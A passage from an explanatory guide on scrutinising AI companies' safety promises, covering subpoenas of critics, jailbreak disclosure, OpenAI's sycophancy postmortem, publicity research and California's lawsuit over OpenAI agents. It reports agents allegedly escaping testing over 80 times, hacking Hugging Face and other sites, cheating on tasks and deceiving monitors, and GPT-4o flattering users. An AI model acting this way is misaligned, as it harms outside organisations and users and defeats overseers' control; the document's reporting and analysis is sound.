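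OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know why, and whether Musk was funding or coordinating the groups that opposed the company. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit. Both groups denied that Musk had funded them.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for some of what OpenAI requested, since a company may fairly want to know who is paying for a legal brief against it. But it is much less clear why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state safety bill. The suspicion also fits the Midas Project poorly, since the group has criticised Musk's company, xAI, for breaking its own safety rules. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, said publicly at the time that the episode "doesn't seem great".

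OpenAI may not have meant to intimidate anyone, but a small group still has to spend money and time responding to a broad subpoena. Critics can prepare for one by keeping their funding records in order, deciding in advance how long they keep messages, and knowing which lawyer they would call. Once a subpoena arrives or a lawsuit is likely, they must not delete anything relevant. They can ask the court to narrow the demand.

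#### Confidential sources

Subpoenas can also expose people who talk to critics in confidence. California protects journalists from being held in contempt of court for refusing to name a source, but a campaign group may not qualify, and a federal court may apply different rules. So a group should never promise absolute secrecy. Before the source says anything sensitive, the group and the source should agree on what the group may publish, how it may describe the source, and what it will do if a court demands the name.

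The group should avoid writing down names it doesn't need, because the safest record is one it never made. Small details in the published text can also identify a source. If only three people attended a meeting, quoting what someone said there gives the company a short list of suspects.

Readers still need a way to judge a source they can't identify. According to Dellinger, Hendrycks wrote that "numerous" AI safety groups had privately agreed with the MisAnthropic Statement but felt unable to sign for fear of losing relationships or funding. If true, that is an important problem for everyone who relies on those groups to monitor Anthropic. But "numerous" could mean five or fifty. Hendrycks could have said how many groups there were, and how many received money from people connected with Anthropic, without naming any of them.

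#### Details that would help someone misuse a model

Publishing a method that still works, to prove that a safeguard fails, helps the people the safeguard was meant to stop. A critic can leave out the exact wording that got past the filter, because the public usually needs to know only which safeguard failed, how often, and how much skill and time it took to defeat it.

Readers can learn that a safeguard is imperfect without seeing the jailbreaks that defeat it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, disclosed how many universal jailbreaks outside testers had found and how long one took to develop.

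The author can send the full method to the company first and agree on a publication date, which is standard practice with software flaws. Security researchers often allow about 90 days. Without a date, a company could delay the announcement indefinitely by saying it was still working on a fix. In the meantime, a trusted outside expert can confirm the finding so that readers don't have to take the author's word for it.

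### When a company reports its own lapse

A company usually learns of a lapse before anyone else, and it can describe what happened without guessing. Its report should say:

- which promise or rule it failed to follow, quoted with its date;
- what happened, when it happened, and when the company found out;
- who was affected, and whether the company has told them;
- whether its own checks found the problem or somebody outside did;
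- what it still doesn't know;
- what it has changed, and when it will report on whether the change worked.

One good example is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. A week earlier, the company had released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

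The report is convincing because it contains things OpenAI would have preferred not to admit. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because its measurements looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI wrote that this was the wrong decision. It also admitted that none of the tests it used to decide whether a model was ready checked for this problem. It promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the other measurements look good.

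The report has weaknesses. OpenAI didn't estimate how many people had received harmful advice, and it set no date for reporting on its new promises. It also didn't identify any existing commitment it had broken, so the gap was between its conduct and what the public expected. A company might find it harder to be this frank about a breach of SB 53, because an admission could be used against it in court. But the company could still give the public most of the information they need by reporting the facts and dates without conceding a violation.

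Critics can make companies more likely to report their own lapses by treating those reports fairly. A company has little reason to report a lapse if it will get the same headline as it would for being caught. For Anthropic's late round of tests in 2024, a fair headline would have been "Anthropic reports that it missed its own deadline by three days", which credits the company for reporting the lapse and still records it.

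### Whether publicity changes conduct

The best evidence that public criticism works comes from workplace safety. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. From 2009, OSHA's regional offices generally issued a press release when an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

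Johnson compared cases just above the limit with cases just below it, because comparing all the publicised workplaces with all the others would be misleading when the publicised ones had committed worse violations. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, and their neighbours are probably similar too, but OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the first workplace. Any later difference between the two groups of neighbours is therefore probably due to the publicity.

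Johnson found that after OSHA issued a press release about a workplace, inspections recorded 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Workers also suffered fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

This is a large effect, and it appeared at workplaces OSHA had not named. Their owners seem to have concluded that OSHA could name them next. Johnson's evidence suggests they were partly worried about how their own workers would react.

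Other research on publicity is more mixed. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied water suppliers in Massachusetts after a federal rule required the larger ones to send customers yearly reports that included any violations. They estimated that the rule cut those suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 per cent, which supports the case for making companies report their own lapses. The evidence from restaurants is weaker. In a famous study, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hygiene grades in restaurant windows in Los Angeles reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20 per cent. But when Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the data in 2019, they found no such effect. They attributed the apparent fall largely to a regional salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures.

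#### How far this applies to AI companies

Johnson's result applies only partly to AI. OSHA's press releases came from a government agency that had inspected the workplace and imposed a fine, so few readers would have doubted the basic facts. A non-profit's reading of an ambiguous sentence has much less authority. The neighbouring workplaces also knew that an inspector might visit them, but no inspector regularly checks whether AI companies follow their frameworks. There are too few frontier developers to repeat Johnson's comparison, so his 73 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for AI.

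The way publicity worked may carry over better to AI. Companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety, so they have at least as much reason as a factory owner to worry about what their staff think.

In a few cases, AI companies have also acted soon after public criticism. OpenAI released former staff from agreements never to criticise it soon after Vox reported on them in May 2024. Google published its missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro within weeks of critical press coverage, though it had already said that a report was coming. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o after users complained. These cases suggest that companies respond quickly when the remedy is easy, such as publishing a document or restoring an earlier model. They don't show that publicity would make a company give up months of progress or a valuable product, and without a comparison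 group nobody can be sure what the companies would have done without the publicity.

A factory can't rewrite the safety rules after bad publicity, but an AI company can replace a precise promise with a vague one, leaving no breach to report next time. Critics can make this less attractive by publicising a weakened promise as prominently as a broken one.

Under OSHA's policy, an employer could roughly tell in advance which violations would lead to a press release, and that its competitors would be treated the same way. A tracker could also adopt a similar rule, such as publishing a notice whenever any company's system card is more than seven days late. A company would then know the consequence before it decided to launch without a system card.

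## What regulators and courts do with an alleged gap

A critic can publish a notice about an AI company but can't search its files or make it pay, so the critic needs an official with legal powers to take up the case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken up an accusation about OpenAI's testing, first through an inquiry and then through a lawsuit. None of the lawsuit's allegations has been proved.

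### California's case against OpenAI

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack. On 30 September his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which lets an official demand information before suing. The California Department of Justice, which he heads, said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law. He sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks after the subpoena.

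The same office took much longer to sue 23andMe, a genetic testing company whose data breach became public in October 2023. It sued in May 2026, according to a collection of announcements headed by the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $4.6 Million Settlement, Consumer Relief with Mortgage Servicer* (2026). In both suits, the state argues that the company's security was poor and that its public assurances about security were misleading. In the 23andMe suit, the state could also cite specific laws on genetic privacy and data security.

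#### The two claims

California's complaint against OpenAI is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), and makes two claims. The first, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is for public nuisance and alleges that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

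The first claim depends partly on what OpenAI told the public. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also calls the company's broader promises about safety and security deceptive. In the state's account, reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI was in fact developing models that cheat on tasks and "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior".

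The assurance of constant oversight is the easiest of these to test, because a single unmonitored run would contradict it. OpenAI wrote in August that its monitoring had not covered every training run. The state still has to show when OpenAI gave the assurance and which tests it was describing. A public prosecutor using this law needs to show only that people were likely to be deceived, not that anyone believed the statement and lost money.

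The complaint also alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that its voluntary Preparedness Framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). That article is an AI-assisted summary, so anyone quoting the allegation should check it against the complaint. If a court accepts this argument, companies will find it much harder to treat a voluntary framework as carrying no legal risk.

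The precedents for the nuisance claim are mixed. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for a nuisance because they promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected nuisance claims against makers of opioid painkillers. OpenAI's position is worse than the paint companies' in one respect, since it ran the dangerous systems itself. But a nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the known victims so far are particular organisations. The state therefore relies heavily on possible future harm, including attacks "on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions", as quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

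#### Whether SB 53 is part of the case

Neither claim is brought under SB 53, and the state is requesting penalties of $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 could still be relevant, because that older law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. Anyone who wants to write that California ignored SB 53 should first check whether the complaint mentions it.

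There are plausible reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53's incident reporting rules probably didn't cover the hack, and its ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 also might not require OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework, since OpenAI has published its Governance Framework to comply with the law.

#### What the figure of 80 counts

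According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" in tests. Retellings make the figure sound more alarming. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes Bonta's office describing the hack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". The summary attached to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) says agents escaped more than 80 times "and launched unauthorized cyberattacks".

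IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A "loss of control" could mean that an agent broke into another company or that it visited a website without permission. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack.

The figure is still good evidence that control failed often, because OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate it. However, the public knows of the admission only through the state. According to NPR, the figure is also higher than the number of incidents OpenAI has disclosed publicly. A dated list of the incidents, with a line on what the agent did in each, would be more useful than the total.

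#### OpenAI's answer

Drew Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesperson, told NPR that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has found. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published since the hack and its notices to affected organisations.

Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems also hacked into places they shouldn't have. Pointing to them is a weak legal defence, because a whole industry can be careless, and a danger that other developers have also identified is harder to call unforeseeable. The comparison is more persuasive as an argument about fairness. The suit draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, so a rival might conclude that it is safer to disclose less. Regulators could reduce that incentive by asking every large developer the same questions and treating self-reported incidents more leniently.

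The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. California alleges in its complaint that the company handed over little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA. Bonta's office also says OpenAI did not answer detailed questions about the incidents, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times, Myrow reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can give many briefings and still hand over few documents. A judge could compare the subpoena with what OpenAI produced.

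In the most recent news of the case, on 22 November, Bonta repeated in his newsletter his claim that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No reported ruling has decided whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

#### How long it might take

A company sued in California often begins by arguing that it broke no law even if every alleged fact is true. If the judge disagrees, the two sides exchange evidence and prepare for trial, though many cases settle before trial.

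Bonta's case against MV Realty, a property company that he accused of trapping homeowners in 40-year agreements, gives a rough idea of how long such a case takes. He and two district attorneys sued in December 2023. Nine months later, they won a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. The company settled in May 2026, two weeks before trial. On the same timetable, California would get a first order against OpenAI in August 2027 and a settlement in April 2029. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models in the complaint several times.

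### What other governments are doing

Most other cases against OpenAI concern people who used ChatGPT, whereas California's concerns organisations that had no dealings with the models that attacked them.

| Who is acting | Legal theory | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| California, over the hack | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Sued on 16 November 2026 |
| Florida, over ChatGPT | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance | Sued on 1 June 2026 |
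| At least eight states, over ChatGPT | Allegations of harm to children and deception of adults; the exact claims may differ by state | Lawsuits filed |
| 42 states, over ChatGPT | No claim filed; the questions mostly concern consumer protection | Subpoena served in June 2026 |
| 15 states, over the hack | No claim filed | Demanded answers and the preservation of records |
| Federal Trade Commission, over the industry | Probably unfair or deceptive practices | Investigation |
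| European Commission, over OpenAI and Anthropic | Duties under the AI Act | Questions to the companies |
| British Columbia, over ChatGPT | Alleged failure to report a user's violent activity before a school shooting | Lawsuit filed |

Florida's suit names Sam Altman personally, along with five OpenAI companies, and asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). California's suit names only the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties it may identify later. Naming an executive puts more pressure on a company, because a settlement can restrict what that person does next. For example, MV Realty's two top executives had to accept a five-year ban on any business in California that needs a real estate licence.

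Florida has identifiable victims, which California mostly lacks. But Florida must show that what a chatbot wrote led to what a person then did, and OpenAI can point to the protections it built in and to other influences in that person's life. Causation is simpler to show in California's case, because OpenAI's own agents did the hacking.

The 42-state investigation could also affect safety promises. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena covers how ChatGPT treats minors and older people, how OpenAI handles health data, and sycophancy, the flaw that made OpenAI withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

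The 15 states that wrote to OpenAI about the hack have not sued, but their demand that it keep its records already has some force because a court can later punish a company that destroys evidence after such a demand. Official statements also need checking. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the prototype mainly responsible for the attack was never on the market.

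A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed the agency's inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Myrow says the inquiry followed the Hugging Face hack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the hack. If Axios is right, the hack can't have been the original reason for the inquiry. Such inquiries can take years, and the agency can close one without accusing anybody.

The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are the mildest step in the table, and they don't imply that either company broke the AI Act. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company just for giving misleading answers to a formal request, so it matters whether these questions were a formal request or an informal letter.

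### How the fines compare

Whether a penalty would hurt a company depends partly on its revenue. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). Annualised revenue projects a recent rate over a full year, so a fast-growing company will have earned less than that in the year itself. At $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $2.3 million an hour.

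| Law and maximum | Illustration | Total | Share of $20 billion | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | The three violations the Midas Project alleges | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| Unfair Competition Law: $2,500 per violation for each defendant | 80 incidents, two defendants | $400,000 | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| Unfair Competition Law, counted differently | 17,600 actions by the attacking agents, two defendants | $88 million | 0.44% | 39 hours |
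| EU AI Act: 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | One fine at the maximum | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

These totals would apply only if the authorities proved everything and got the maximum, so they are not forecasts. No court has decided what would count as one violation in OpenAI's case. The figure of 17,600 actions comes from the complaint, as summarised by Headwaters Wire.

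The total penalty under the Unfair Competition Law depends heavily on how violations are counted, as its two rows in the table show. A court may also count each time the company made a misleading statement to the public. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 275,000 violations. An appeal court later reduced the total to $302 million. California would need to prove 120,000 violations against both OpenAI defendants to reach the $600 million in the last row. The Unfair Competition Law has the smallest fine per violation, but it could produce one of the largest totals if the state can show that OpenAI repeated a misleading assurance often enough.

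Fines under SB 53 are less likely to reach such a total, because its duties mostly concern single documents. A company that publishes one transparency report late has probably committed one violation, regardless of how many people wanted to read it. A week's delay to an important model would cost a large developer much more than $1 million, so the fine alone gives it little reason to wait until the report is ready.

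California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. That could be a large sum, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so it would be hard to calculate how much OpenAI profited from testing them badly.

### Why orders and documents may matter more

Daniel Ho, a professor of technology law at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards. He said discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, could also produce a fuller account of what happened, but he didn't mention the fines.

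#### Court orders

California wants OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A court order would set a minimum standard that only the court could change, whereas OpenAI can rewrite its own frameworks.

The Federal Trade Commission's history with Facebook shows how an order can lead to a large fine later. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid no fine but accepted a 20-year order. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so the 2019 fine depended on the 2012 order.

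The same case also shows that outside assessments can miss serious problems. The order required them regularly, and in 2017 the firm Facebook had hired to do them reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. A year later the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users. An order against OpenAI would be more reliable if the court chose the expert who checks compliance and had that expert report to the judge.

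The order would also be much easier to enforce if it were specific. If it told OpenAI to take "reasonable care", the parties would argue for years about what that meant. It could instead require OpenAI to monitor every test in which a highly capable model can use tools, and to keep the logs for the court's expert. The objection is that judges know little about AI and could lock in a method that soon becomes obsolete. That is a good reason to order results, such as stopping an escaped agent within a set time, and let OpenAI choose the software. The parties can also ask the court to change an order when the technology changes.

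#### Documents

Through discovery, the state could get answers that outsiders can't. It could ask whether OpenAI had a misalignment safeguards report for GPT-5.6 Sol before July, what OpenAI claimed in it, and who saw the warning signs in the weeks before the attack. Managers would have to answer under oath. The evidence could also show that OpenAI acted more carefully than its critics believe.

The public won't automatically see this evidence. Documents usually stay between the two sides until somebody files them in court or uses them at trial, and OpenAI can ask the judge to seal trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. A settlement could also end the case before most of the evidence comes out. The state can make publication a condition of settling, as American states did in 1998, when their settlements with cigarette makers opened millions of internal documents to the public.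 Researchers still use those documents.

### What a regulator needs from an outside complaint

Outside groups can influence what a regulator investigates. In June 2026 Bonta announced a $4.6 million settlement with Select Portfolio Servicing, a mortgage company, after an investigation that relied partly on information from two legal aid and advocacy groups. His office found, among other things, that the company had sent statements wrongly telling borrowers they owed late fees for payments they were allowed to miss.

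A complaint about an AI company should be just as specific, and it should concern something the regulator can act on. In April 2025 a coalition of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, in San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Supervising charities is part of his job, so he couldn't say the matter was someone else's responsibility. That October he agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company accepted conditions, some of them about safety. The petition alone doesn't explain that result, because his office was already looking into the restructuring.

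The critic's saved copies are especially useful at this stage. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office said it had personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements. It alleged everything else "upon information and belief", meaning it had grounds to believe those claims but still had to prove them. A dated copy of a promise therefore gives the state a fact it can check for itself at the start of the case.

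Suppose Larch's chief executive told a newspaper in April that outside testers had received their full two weeks with the new model, when they had received four days. A complaint to California's attorney general would need:

- the statement, word for word, with its date and a saved copy;
- the law it may have broken, which here is SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with the Unfair Competition Law as an alternative;
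- the evidence that it was false, such as the testers' own record of their access, and how the critic obtained it;
- why it mattered, for example because customers relied on the tests when they bought access to the model;
- the documents that would settle the matter, and who has them;
- Larch's reply, and the best argument in its favour.

Critics tend not to say which documents a regulator should request, although that is the part of a complaint a regulator can use most. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told Fortune that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, had helped to confirm that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A complaint that only calls this unconvincing gives an investigator nothing to follow up. In a better complaint, the critic would ask for the group's written judgement, its date and the test results the group saw, and would also ask which document OpenAI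 was treating as its frontier AI framework in February.

The complaint should also be short and free of jargon. Bonta's office announced in 2025 that it would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), but someone without that expertise may read the complaint first. A one-page summary with the evidence attached lets that person pass the complaint to the right colleague. The complaint should not identify a confidential source until a lawyer has established how the office would protect the source.

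California accepts such information from anyone through an online form. The EU's AI Act gives a formal right to complain about a general-purpose model only to companies that build their own products on it. Their complaint must identify the provider's contact point, the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for believing the provider broke them. A campaign group can still write to the Commission, but it would do better to find a company that builds on the model and is willing to sign the complaint.
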